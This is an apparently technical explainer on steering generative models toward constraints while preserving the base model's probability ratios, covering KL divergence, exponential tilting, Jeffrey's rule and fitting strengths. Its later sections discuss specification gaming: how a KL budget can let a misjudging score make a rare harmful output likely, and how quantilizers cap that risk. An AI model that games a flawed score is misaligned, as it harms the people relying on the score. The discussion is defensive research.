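# Steering a generative model with soft constraints while preserving its base distribution

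## What it means to preserve a base distribution

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data. For each request, it assigns a probability to every output it could produce and draws one at random according to those probabilities. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution.

Steering a model means changing this distribution so that outputs with some wanted property become more likely. A publisher may want a story-writing model to avoid violence, or a programmer may want code that passes its tests. Usually the rest of the model's behaviour, such as the range of plots or the choice among working programs, is already fine, so the aim is to change only that one property. This is hard because the common ways of pushing a model toward a property also cause unintended changes to other probabilities.

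The base model is the model before steering, and a(y) is the probability it assigns to output y. Many papers use "base model" only for a language model trained solely to predict text. Most of the experiments below start from such a model, but the mathematics does not depend on this.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define a language model as a function from a prompt to a distribution over strings of text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps, a formula that *SetPO* (2026) takes as its starting point:

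a(y | x) = a(y₁ | x) × a(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × a(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the output tokens. Everything below concerns one prompt at a time, so the notation mostly omits x.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The model gives probability 0.3 to opening with "It's", then 0.9 to "Paris", then 0.8 to stopping there. The output "It's Paris" therefore has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. Other wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", have their own probabilities, and the chance of getting Paris in some wording is the sum over all such strings. Nobody can compute this sum directly for longer outputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens.

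A requirement usually concerns the finished output, but the model only provides probabilities for the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that making a Paris-type answer more likely requires adjusting the probabilities of the first token. Much of the practical difficulty of steering comes from this mismatch.

### Kinds of constraint

The simplest requirement is a yes-or-no test, written as a verifier v(y) that returns 1 if output y passes and 0 if it fails. A proof checker is one example. When yes or no is too coarse, a numerical score r(y) measures how well y meets the requirement. Many papers call this score a reward.

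Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) distinguished two kinds of constraint in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. A pointwise constraint applies to every output, such as a requirement that each text be about sports. A distributional constraint applies to the share of outputs with some property, such as a requirement that half of the texts mention a female character, so no individual text can satisfy or break it. They wanted to address social bias, which pointwise constraints handle badly because they could only put women in all of the texts or in none.

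A hard constraint requires every output to have a given property. A soft constraint makes the property more likely by a chosen amount but still allows outputs without it. One way to specify that amount is with a target rate, μ, which is the share of outputs that should pass the verifier after steering. The base rate, A₁, is the share that pass before steering.

A constraint can also be partial, meaning that it covers only some features of the output or only some prompts. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) analyse a constraint that is both partial and distributional. For prompts on which reasonable people disagree, a developer sets the mix of perspectives that the answers should express, within some tolerance. Their solution multiplies the probability of every answer from a given perspective by the same factor, the perspective's new share divided by its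 old share, so the distribution within each perspective doesn't change. They start from a model already optimised for a reward, so the distribution worth preserving need not be the original one.

### Ratio preservation

The common factor in that solution leads to a general test. A steered distribution p preserves the base model's ratios if

p(y) / p(y′) = a(y) / a(y′) whenever the constraint treats y and y′ alike.

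Two outputs count as alike if they both pass or both fail the verifier or, when a score is used instead, if their scores are equal.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses the example of a model with five possible outputs, whose probabilities are a = (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The first three pass the verifier, so the base rate is 0.50.

A hard constraint sets the probabilities of the two failing outputs to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.50. This gives (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Output 2 is still 2.2 times as likely as output 1.

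A soft version in which 90% of outputs pass multiplies the probability of each passing output by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and of each failing output by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The result is (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). The passing outputs keep their proportions, and the two failing outputs remain equally likely. Only the ratios between passing and failing outputs change. For example, output 4 was 2.5 times as likely as output 1 and is now less than a third as likely.

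A model that always gives output 1 also passes every time, so the pass rate cannot distinguish it from the filtered model. But it never gives outputs 2 and 3, both of which the base model gave more often than output 1. This is the extreme case of mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on a few outputs although many are acceptable. Reinforcement learning can cause mode collapse, and less extreme cases are easier to miss. Another of Dymetman's distributions, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), passes 98% of the time, more often than the soft version, but it makes output 3 nearly 18 times as likely as output 1. In the base model, output 3 was 1.8 times as likely.

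Preserving these ratios can still change how often other properties occur. Suppose outputs 1 and 4 are in verse. The base model writes verse 35% of the time and the filtered model 20%, even though every required ratio is intact, because verse outputs in this model are more likely to fail the filter. Keeping verse at 35% requires a second, distributional constraint, which the framework of Khalifa and colleagues permits. The ratio between outputs 1 and 2 could then change, because the constraints would treat them differently.

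### KL divergence

The ratio test gives a verdict on each pair of outputs. To express in one number how far a whole distribution has moved, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from p to a is

KL(p ‖ a) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / a(y) ),

summed over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

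If only passing and failing matter, there are two outcomes and the sum has two terms:

μ ln(μ / A₁) + (1 − μ) ln( (1 − μ) / (1 − A₁) )

If steering raises the rate from a base of 0.5 to a target of 0.9, the KL divergence from the steered model to the base model is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, and the divergence from the base model to the steered model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. The divergence from the filtered model to the base model is 0.693 nats, but the reverse is infinite because the base model gives positive probability to outputs that the filtered model rules out.

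The formula for the full sum, applied to the five outputs, gives the following.

| Distribution | Passes | KL to base, pass/fail only | KL to base, all five outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft version | 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 0.595 | 1.223 |
| Always output 1 | 100% | 0.693 | 2.303 |

The columns agree in the first two rows, so no distribution with the same pass rate can be closer to the base model. In the last two rows, the excess distance from the base model comes entirely from changes in the relative probabilities of outputs that pass.

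A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the KL divergence over whole outputs as a sum over token positions. Each term compares the steered and base models' next-token distributions, averaged over the text the steered model has written up to that position. We can therefore estimate the total by sampling from the steered model.

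### What a model loses when its ratios change

Diversity is the most visible loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 language models through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Two finished models kept 38% and 34% of the starting model's diversity. On story prompts, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories in over 97% of comparisons.

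Part of such a fall in diversity is welcome, since wrong answers add variety too. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on the programming test MBPP and under 10% on another, HumanEval. Under ratio preservation, a model could lose diversity by dropping wrong answers but not by narrowing among the right ones. That narrowing can make majority voting less effective. Two Olmo variants each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but a majority vote over 16 samples added 15 points for the one with twice the diversity among correct answers and 7 points for the other.

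Sometimes the user wants the frequencies themselves. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10. The version Meta trained to follow instructions answered 7 most of the time, while the base model came much closer to a uniform spread. They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the probabilities of their next move. Per hundred games, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and its instruction-trained version lost 50 more than it won.

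The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a smaller margin. Preserving a distribution preserves its faults, so a fair draw may need a separate constraint or additional training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on prompts with known target distributions made 12 models better at sampling from such distributions, including families of distributions not seen in training.

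How often a model gives an answer also indicates its confidence in that answer. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 70% of the time are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained versions were overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. The base model is an imperfect reference here too, because its calibration also broke down on mathematics problems when it reasoned step by step before answering.

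Training for one task can damage unrelated knowledge. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use and tested it on other benchmarks. The KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model had forgotten. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. For the classifier, they could also compute the fully correct distribution closest to the base model, and training on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. This is fairly direct evidence that staying close to the base model reduces forgetting, though it comes from a toy network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation (0.52) in language models, and cases where a larger divergence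 did not bring more forgetting.

Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. With enough training, the models could no longer give the opposite side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it, and mostly could not identify which answer that was. In Llama 3.1, a little training on identification questions restored both abilities, from near zero to over 90%, and the model still largely defaulted to the side it had been trained toward.

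Rare but valid answers are the easiest to lose without noticing. If a correct proof has probability 0.01, there is a 92% chance of seeing it at least once in 256 samples. If steering cuts that probability to 0.0001, the chance drops to 2.5%, while success on a single try barely changes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make this point about formal theorem proving, where a model may reach the harder theorems only through unusual derivations. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that reinforcement learning can lose such solutions because it samples too few outputs per prompt to find and reward them, leaving a model that succeeds more often on a single try but less often over many. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this trade-off for an idealised model whose solution strategies are shared across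 prompts. Once those strategies specialise, every update that raises average single-try success lowers success on some prompt.

There are three ways to make a model's distribution meet a constraint while preserving the rest of it. Sampling methods select or reweight the model's outputs without changing its weights, while training methods change the weights. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it alters the values the network computes internally as it generates each token.

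## Turning a requirement into a target distribution

Sampling, training and activation steering all need a target distribution. The requirement alone doesn't determine one, because many distributions can meet it. The usual choice is the distribution p that meets the requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the base model a, KL(p ‖ a). It preserves the base model's probability ratios between outputs that the requirement treats alike, and it has an explicit formula for the common kinds of requirement.

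### When every output must pass

For a pointwise constraint, the target distribution is the filtered model g, where g(y) = a(y)/A₁ if y passes the verifier and g(y) = 0 if it fails. Here a is the base model and A₁ is the probability that an output sampled from it passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) gives a short proof that g is closer to the base model than any other distribution of passing outputs.

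Take any distribution p that produces only passing outputs. On those outputs a(y) = A₁ g(y), so

KL(p ‖ a) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / (A₁ g(y)) ) = KL(p ‖ g) + ln(1/A₁).

Setting p equal to g makes the first term zero, which shows that ln(1/A₁) is the divergence of the filtered model itself. Therefore

KL(p ‖ a) = KL(p ‖ g) + KL(g ‖ a).

The last term does not depend on p, and KL(p ‖ g) is zero only when p equals g, so the filtered model is the unique minimizer.

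If every output must pass, the KL divergence from the base model is at least ln(1/A₁), where A₁ is the fraction of the base model's outputs that pass. This minimum is about 0.1 nats if 90% of them pass and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand does. Even a perfect method therefore produces a large KL divergence when the required property is rare, so a large divergence is not in itself a sign of damage.

Because the filtered model keeps the base model's probability ratios between outputs that pass, Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering does not distort the model's knowledge over those outputs. This conclusion does not cover rejected outputs, which may include true ones. For example, a base model might be 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, but a verifier that banned the word "America" would remove the true sentence and keep the false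 one.

### When the requirement concerns averages

Khalifa and colleagues describe outputs by features so that they can cover distributional constraints as well. A feature φ(y) is any number we can compute from an output, and a constraint fixes its average under the new model. If the feature is 1 for texts that mention a woman and 0 for the rest, its average is the share of texts that mention a woman. A score r(y) can also be a feature.

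Let φ₁ to φₖ be the features and μ₁ to μₖ their required averages. The distribution that meets these constraints at the lowest KL divergence has the form

p(y) = a(y) exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y) ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This reweighting is exponential tilting, and each λ is the strength with which its feature pulls. A positive λ favours outputs with a high value of the feature, and a λ of zero leaves the feature out of the formula.

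The proof starts with a tilted distribution p whose averages are correct and compares it with any other distribution c that has the same averages. From the definition of KL divergence,

KL(c ‖ a) − KL(c ‖ p) = Σ c(y) ln( p(y) / a(y) ) = λ₁μ₁ + … + λₖμₖ − ln Z.

The right-hand side depends on the required averages but not on any other detail of c. It therefore has the same value for every distribution that meets the constraints, including p. When c is p, the left-hand side is KL(p ‖ a), so for every such c

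KL(c ‖ a) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ a).

Since KL(c ‖ p) is positive unless c equals p, the tilted distribution p is the closest to the base model among all distributions that meet the constraints. This equation is called the Pythagorean identity because KL divergence takes the place of squared distance in Pythagoras' theorem. Geometrically, p is the foot of the perpendicular from the base model to the set of those distributions.

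The identity splits a distribution's divergence from the base model into the part needed to meet the requirement and the excess. In the five-output example, the distribution that passes 98% of the time has an excess of 0.628 nats, which is exactly its divergence from the tilted distribution with the same pass rate.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) state in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* that finite strengths exist exactly when the required averages lie strictly inside the range that distributions over the base model's outputs can reach. No distribution can satisfy a requirement that 40% of texts concern sport and 50% concern tennis, since tennis is a sport. A requirement that all texts concern sport is possible but lies at the edge of the range, so its λ would have to be infinite.

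The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues use also covers requirements that every output must meet. We first remove every output that has zero probability under all permitted distributions, then tilt the rest. If all texts must be about sport and half must mention a woman, we filter for sport and then tilt toward texts that mention a woman. Their software skips the filter and uses a large finite λ, which is simpler. A λ of 10 multiplies the odds of a sports text by about 22,000.

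These results are much older than language models. *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (Gaifman, 2012) recounts that E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that a rational prior should have the greatest entropy among all distributions with the required expected values. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and maximising it is the same as minimising KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Solomon Kullback's 1959 book allowed any starting distribution and showed that a tilted distribution with the required averages is the closest to it. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) proves the converse, that with finitely many such constraints the closest distribution must have the tilted form, apart from outputs that it excludes entirely. Csiszar also warned against taking the geometry too literally, because KL divergence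 is not a true distance, even when made symmetric by adding its two directions.

### How tilting changes ratios

With a single score r, dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

p(y) / p(y′) = [ a(y) / a(y′) ] × exp( λ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ).

Two outputs with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the base distribution. If one scores higher, each extra point multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^λ. A yes-or-no verifier has only two scores, so every passing output gains the same factor over every failing one. In the soft version of the five-output example, that factor was 9, so λ was ln 9, or about 2.2.

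Suppose readers rate a model's stories as dull (0), fair (1) or gripping (2). The base model's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, for an average of 0.7. Raising the average to 1.2 requires an e^λ of about 2.13 and changes the shares to 24.4%, 31.2% and 44.4%. Any two gripping stories keep their relative probabilities, but a gripping story's probability is multiplied by 2.13 relative to a fair one and by 4.55 relative to a dull one.

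The spacing of these factors comes from measuring closeness with KL(p ‖ a). If we minimise KL(a ‖ p) instead, the shares become 26.9%, 26.2% and 46.9%. That solution also preserves every ratio within a rating, as do the solutions for a wide family of other divergences, so the choice of divergence affects only how probability moves between ratings. Smith and colleagues give the practical reason for choosing KL(p ‖ a) that we can compute it for several classes of generative model. A further reason is that KL(a ‖ p) is infinite for every candidate under a hard constraint, so we can't use it to rank them.

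Tilting also depends on the scores' values, not just their order. If gripping stories scored 3 instead of 2, the target would change even though the readers' order of preference stayed the same. When only the order is meaningful, it is safer to specify the desired share for each rating directly, which leads to a rule from the philosophy of belief.

### Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary conditioning is a rule for revising beliefs after learning that something is certainly true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for less decisive evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. The glimpse might raise someone's probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70% without making them certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule is to adopt the new probabilities for the colours and leave all probabilities conditional on a colour unchanged.

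For a generative model, the colours become groups of outputs that do not overlap and together cover everything. If group E has base share a(E) and wanted share q(E), then every output y in E gets

p(y) = a(y) × q(E) / a(E).

To change the shares of dull, fair and gripping stories from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%, we multiply the probability of each dull story by 0.4 and each gripping story by 2.5, and leave fair stories unchanged. The filtered model is the case in which the group that passes the filter gets all the probability. The mix of perspectives that Dierking and colleagues derived follows the same rule, with one group for each perspective.

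Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) that Jeffrey's rule minimises KL divergence. The reason is that KL divergence splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

KL(p ‖ a) = Σ q(E) ln( q(E) / a(E) ) + Σ q(E) KL( p(· | E) ‖ a(· | E) ).

Both sums run over the groups, and p(· | E) is the distribution within group E. The wanted shares fix the first sum. The second is zero exactly when the distribution within every group stays the same, which is Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule is also an exponential tilt with one feature per group, and the strength for group E is ln( q(E) / a(E) ).

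Jeffrey's rule is appropriate for updating beliefs only if the evidence bears on the groups and nothing else. A glimpse that reveals the cloth's texture as well as its colour breaks this condition. In steering, the equivalent condition is that the developer wants the relative probabilities within each group to stay the same.

### Fitting the strengths

For a single yes-or-no property, the base rate and the target rate determine λ. With several features or a graded score there is usually no such formula, as Dymetman notes. We need to find the λ that gives the right averages under the tilted distribution, but we cannot yet draw samples from that distribution. Khalifa and colleagues solve this with samples from the base model:

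1. Draw N outputs y₁ to y_N from the base model and compute their features.
2. For a trial λ, give each output the weight wⱼ = exp(λ · φ(yⱼ)), where λ · φ stands for λ₁φ₁ + … + λₖφₖ.
3. Estimate the average of each feature under the tilted distribution as Σ wⱼ φ(yⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.
4. Adjust λ until these estimates match the required averages.

This technique is self-normalised importance sampling. The weights correct for sampling from the base model instead of the tilted one, and dividing by their sum removes the need to know Z. The same N outputs can be reused for every trial λ, so the search for λ requires no further generation.

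Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled stories have a woman as the main character and the target is half. Each of those stories gets weight e^λ and each of the other 700 gets weight 1. The estimated share is 300e^λ / (300e^λ + 700), which equals one half when e^λ = 7/3, or λ ≈ 0.85.

Khalifa and colleagues adjusted λ by gradient descent and stopped when the squared distance between the estimated and required averages fell below 0.01. For a single share this is a loose standard, since it allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. Smith and colleagues instead choose the λ that maximises

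λ · μ − ln( (1/N) Σ exp(λ · φ(yⱼ)) ).

This function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard software finds it when one exists. The slope is zero at the maximum, which is the matching condition in step 4. The error in λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The samples become less informative as the tilt gets stronger. Khalifa and colleagues steered a model that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of which were initially about women. Raising this share to half gives each biography of a woman 12.5 times the weight of any other. A standard formula for effective sample size implies that 1,000 weighted samples are then about as precise as 270 unweighted ones. If one output in 10,000 has the property, a batch of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and in that case no λ works. Many simultaneous constraints cause similar problems.

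Instead of fitting λ to the target, one can minimise the squared distance from the target plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the base distribution. Smith and colleagues show that this also produces an exponential tilt, but with a different λ. In the example with 30% women, a weight of 0.1 on the KL divergence gives 46.5% women instead of 50%. Such a penalty falls short of the target but still preserves the probability ratios within each group.

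### What the target does not preserve

We can divide the same model's stories by topic as well as by the main character's gender. In the base model, 5% are science stories about women, 25% are other stories about women, 35% are science stories about men, and 35% are other stories about men. In total, 30% of the stories are about women and 40% are science stories.

To raise the share of stories about women from 30% to 50%, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every story about a woman by 5/3 and of every story about a man by 5/7. Relative probabilities within each gender stay the same, so science is still the topic of one in six stories about women and half of those about men. But science falls from 40% of all stories to 33.3%, because more of the stories are now about women, and those are less often about science.

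For a yes-or-no constraint, this side effect has a simple formula. If s₁ is the share of some other property among passing outputs and s₀ its share among failing outputs, the minimum-KL target changes the property's overall share by

(μ − A₁) × (s₁ − s₀).

Here that is 0.2 × (1/6 − 1/2), a fall of 6.7 percentage points. If a property is equally common in both groups, its share doesn't change. For a graded score, the property's share initially changes at a rate equal to the property's covariance with the score, so correlated properties move together.

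Holding science at 40% requires a second constraint. The groupings by gender and by topic overlap, so applying Jeffrey's rule once to each doesn't satisfy both constraints. Correcting the genders lowers science to 33.3%, and then correcting the topics lowers the share of women to 47.5%. Correcting the genders again leaves science at 39.1%. The errors shrink with each round, and the four shares settle at about 0.109, 0.391, 0.291 and 0.209. Statisticians have used this procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, since 1940 to adjust tables to known totals. Csiszar proved that on a finite set it converges to the minimum-KL distribution for any set of compatible linear constraints.

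The table below adds a third target, in which science has 40% of the stories within each gender.

| Distribution | Women, science | Women, other | Men, science | Men, other | Science overall | Science among women | KL to base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 40% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Women at 50% | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0.087 |
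| Women at 50%, science at 40% | 0.109 | 0.391 | 0.291 | 0.209 | 40% | 21.8% | 0.098 |
| Women at 50%, science at 40% within each gender | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 40% | 40% | 0.174 |

Holding the overall share of science stories fixed adds only 0.011 nats to the KL divergence from changing gender alone, but it multiplies the base odds of a science story within each gender by 1.39. Those odds are still five times as high for men as for women, so the link between gender and topic remains. Removing that link nearly doubles the KL divergence. All three targets preserve the base probability ratio between any two stories with the same gender and topic.

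### Choosing which properties to hold fixed

Each target in the table is the distribution closest to the base model under its own set of constraints, so the choice between them depends on the publisher's purpose rather than on the mathematics. A publisher who thinks the model writes well about women but too rarely would constrain gender alone. One who also has to fill a science list needs another constraint on the overall topic mix. If the complaint is that the model seldom writes about women as scientists, the first two targets preserve the pattern the publisher wants to remove.

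A requirement worded as a proportion within a group can change the size of the group. Suppose the publisher asks only that women be the main characters in half of the science stories. The minimum-KL target meets this requirement but also lowers the share of science stories from 40% to 30.6%. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.146 nats, compared with 0.165 for a target that balances the science stories and keeps their share at 40%. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that minimising KL divergence is a bad way to revise beliefs, because learning about proportions within a group seems to be no reason to think the group is smaller. The objection is weaker for steering, because a developer who sees the side effect can forbid it. Even so, a constraint on proportions within a group should usually come with one on the group's size.

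A developer can find many side effects before changing the model. The base samples used to fit λ also show how common other properties are in each group, so the formula above predicts how far each will move. The developer can then constrain only the properties whose predicted change is unacceptable. Constraining a property that would not have moved has no effect, because the constraint's fitted strength is zero. This check only covers measured properties, and an unmeasured property that is correlated with the requirement will still move.

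Holding more properties fixed is not always better. Each active constraint adds to the KL divergence, uses up information in the samples and changes ratios that would otherwise have stayed the same. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) study a case near the other extreme. They train a language model so that its completions match the reference completions in the training data in their average activations, measured at three depths of a frozen copy of the model. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution is again an exponential tilt of the base model. But if the features are rich enough, matching their averages determines the whole distribution. In the simplest case, completions are one token long and each possible token has its own feature, so the averages are just the token probabilities. If a developer held that many features at their base values, the distribution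 could not change, so steering would be impossible.

Constraints can also be added later. Khalifa and colleagues show that moving from the base model to the closest distribution that meets the first constraint, and then to the closest one that meets both, gives the same result as imposing both at once. A developer who has already balanced gender can therefore start from that target when adding science. The second step has to enforce both constraints, because correcting topics alone would bring the share of women back down to 47.5%. They suggest reusing the strengths from the first fit, but these are only starting values. In this example, the strength for gender rises from 0.85 to 0.96 once science is held at 40%.

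## Setting the strength when the score may be wrong

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set the strength λ of an exponential tilt indirectly, by maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The maximising distribution is the tilt with λ = 1/β, so a smaller β means a stronger tilt. With a yes-or-no verifier, we can calculate β from the pass rate we want. A graded score makes the choice harder, especially if the score is only a model's estimate of what people like, because a strong tilt then favours outputs the model overrates along with good ones.

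### From a pass rate to a value of β

Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ. Dymetman derives from this the strength that takes a model from base rate A₁ to target rate μ:

λ(μ) = ln( μ / (1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − A₁) / A₁ ).

The KL cost is the pass/fail divergence given earlier, μ ln(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A₁)), and its ceiling is the filtered model's divergence, −ln A₁. For a target of 90%, the formulas give these values:

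| Base rate A₁ | λ | β | KL cost (nats) | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.79 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0 | infinite (no tilt) | 0 | 0.11 |

The effect of a given β on the pass rate therefore depends on the base rate. Setting β to 0.228 multiplies the odds of passing by 81, which raises the pass rate from 1% to 45%, from 10% to 90%, or from 50% to 98.8%. The effect varies in the same way between prompts given to a single model, because some prompts are harder than others.

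Dymetman argues that μ is the more meaningful quantity to specify, and suggests estimating A₁ by running the verifier on a batch of base-model outputs. The estimate need not be very precise. With 100 outputs and a base rate near 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A developer who assumes a base rate of 10% when the true rate is 7% gets a pass rate of 86% instead of 90%.

When the pass rate is already close to 100%, raising it further requires a much larger strength λ but adds little KL divergence from the base distribution. At a base rate of 10%, going from a 90% to a 99.9% pass rate roughly doubles λ, from 4.4 to 9.1, and adds only 0.53 nats. The ideal distribution barely changes over this range, although training with such a small β can make a real model collapse onto a few outputs.

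### Graded scores

With a graded score, small differences in score can produce large probability ratios. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 1 between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 has the same effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that a β this small leaves effectively one solution, even if training reaches its target exactly. β is in the units of the score, so a developer who multiplies every score by ten must multiply β by ten to keep the same target.

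The tilt also exponentiates errors in the score. Suppose readers like two stories equally well, but a scoring model gives the first 0.7 and the second 0.9. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the second story's probability relative to the first by e², or about 7.4. Tilting preserves the base ratios between outputs with equal scores, but those outputs may not be equally good.

To choose β for a graded score, it helps to know in advance how much each value would gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that tilting raises the average score by exactly

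β × [ KL(p ‖ a) + KL(a ‖ p) ].

The tilt formula gives ln(p(y)/a(y)) = r(y)/β − ln Z. Averaging both sides under p gives KL(p ‖ a), and averaging them under a gives −KL(a ‖ p). Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z, so the gain in average score equals β times the sum of the two divergences. In the earlier example of stories rated dull, fair or gripping, raising the average rating from 0.7 to 1.2 requires β = 1.32. The two divergences are 0.191 and 0.187 nats, and 1.32 times their sum is the gain of 0.5.

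A developer can use scored samples from the base model to estimate both the gain and the KL divergence for any β, and can plot the best possible trade-off between them before training anything. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short of this curve.

### What a KL budget allows

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a harmful output that the base model writes once in a million samples. With A₁ = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, the tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by 9. The harmful output's probability rises to nine in a million, and the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the base is 1.76 nats.

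A developer who enforces only a KL limit of 1.76 nats has much less protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso calculate the KL divergence that results from raising an output's probability from q to α and scaling the rest down in proportion. If α is small but much larger than q, the divergence is about α ln(α/q). By the exact formula, 1.76 nats is enough to raise a one-in-a-million output to about 16%. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio p(y)/a(y), and the logarithm of a 160,000-fold increase is only about 12.

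Such a model would pass the verifier only 24% of the time, so checking the pass rate would expose it. By the Pythagorean identity, the tilt is the only distribution with a 90% pass rate and a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the base model. But a model that passes 90% of the time and exceeds this minimum divergence by 0.1 nats can still give the harmful output a probability of 1.5%, about 1,700 times its probability under the tilt.

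### Capping the ratio

The tilted model is safe in this example because no output becomes more than 9 times as likely as before. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule with this kind of cap. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Applied to a generative model, this rule gives the filtered model whose verifier passes the top-scoring 10% of outputs.

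A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely. If every output y has some hidden cost c(y) ≥ 0, its expected cost is therefore

Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ a(y) c(y),

which is at most 1/q times the base model's. The developer need not know what the costs are, and the bound holds however badly the score misjudges them. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

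The guarantee assumes that the hidden part of an output's value is never positive. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be positive without limit. For example, suppose the hidden part is −90 for the top-scoring tenth of outputs and +10 for the rest. Its average under the base model is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer always gets −90.

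Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the given score differed from the real aim. In all three, quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained to maximise the score. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations on the hopping-robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

Applying the cap repeatedly weakens it. An agent that quantilizes ten successive choices separately, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting strategy. For text, the simplest precaution is to apply the cap to the whole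 output rather than to each token.

### When the score is learned

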